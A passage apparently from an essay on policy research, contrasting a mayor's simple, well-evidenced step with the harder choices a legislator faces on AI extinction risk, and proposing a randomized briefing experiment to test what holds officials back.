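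The letters were cheap, the evidence for them was good, and a mayor could send them without anyone else's agreement. A politician who hears that AI might cause human extinction has no step this simple to take. She may have to choose between bills whose effects experts dispute, persuade colleagues who haven't had the briefing, and worry that companies will move their work abroad. Researchers could test whether officials are held back by inattention or by the lack of a step they believe would work. They could brief a random half of a legislature's members on the danger alone and the other half on the danger and a specific bill, then compare how many in each half ask questions, sponsor the bill or give a staff member time to work on it.
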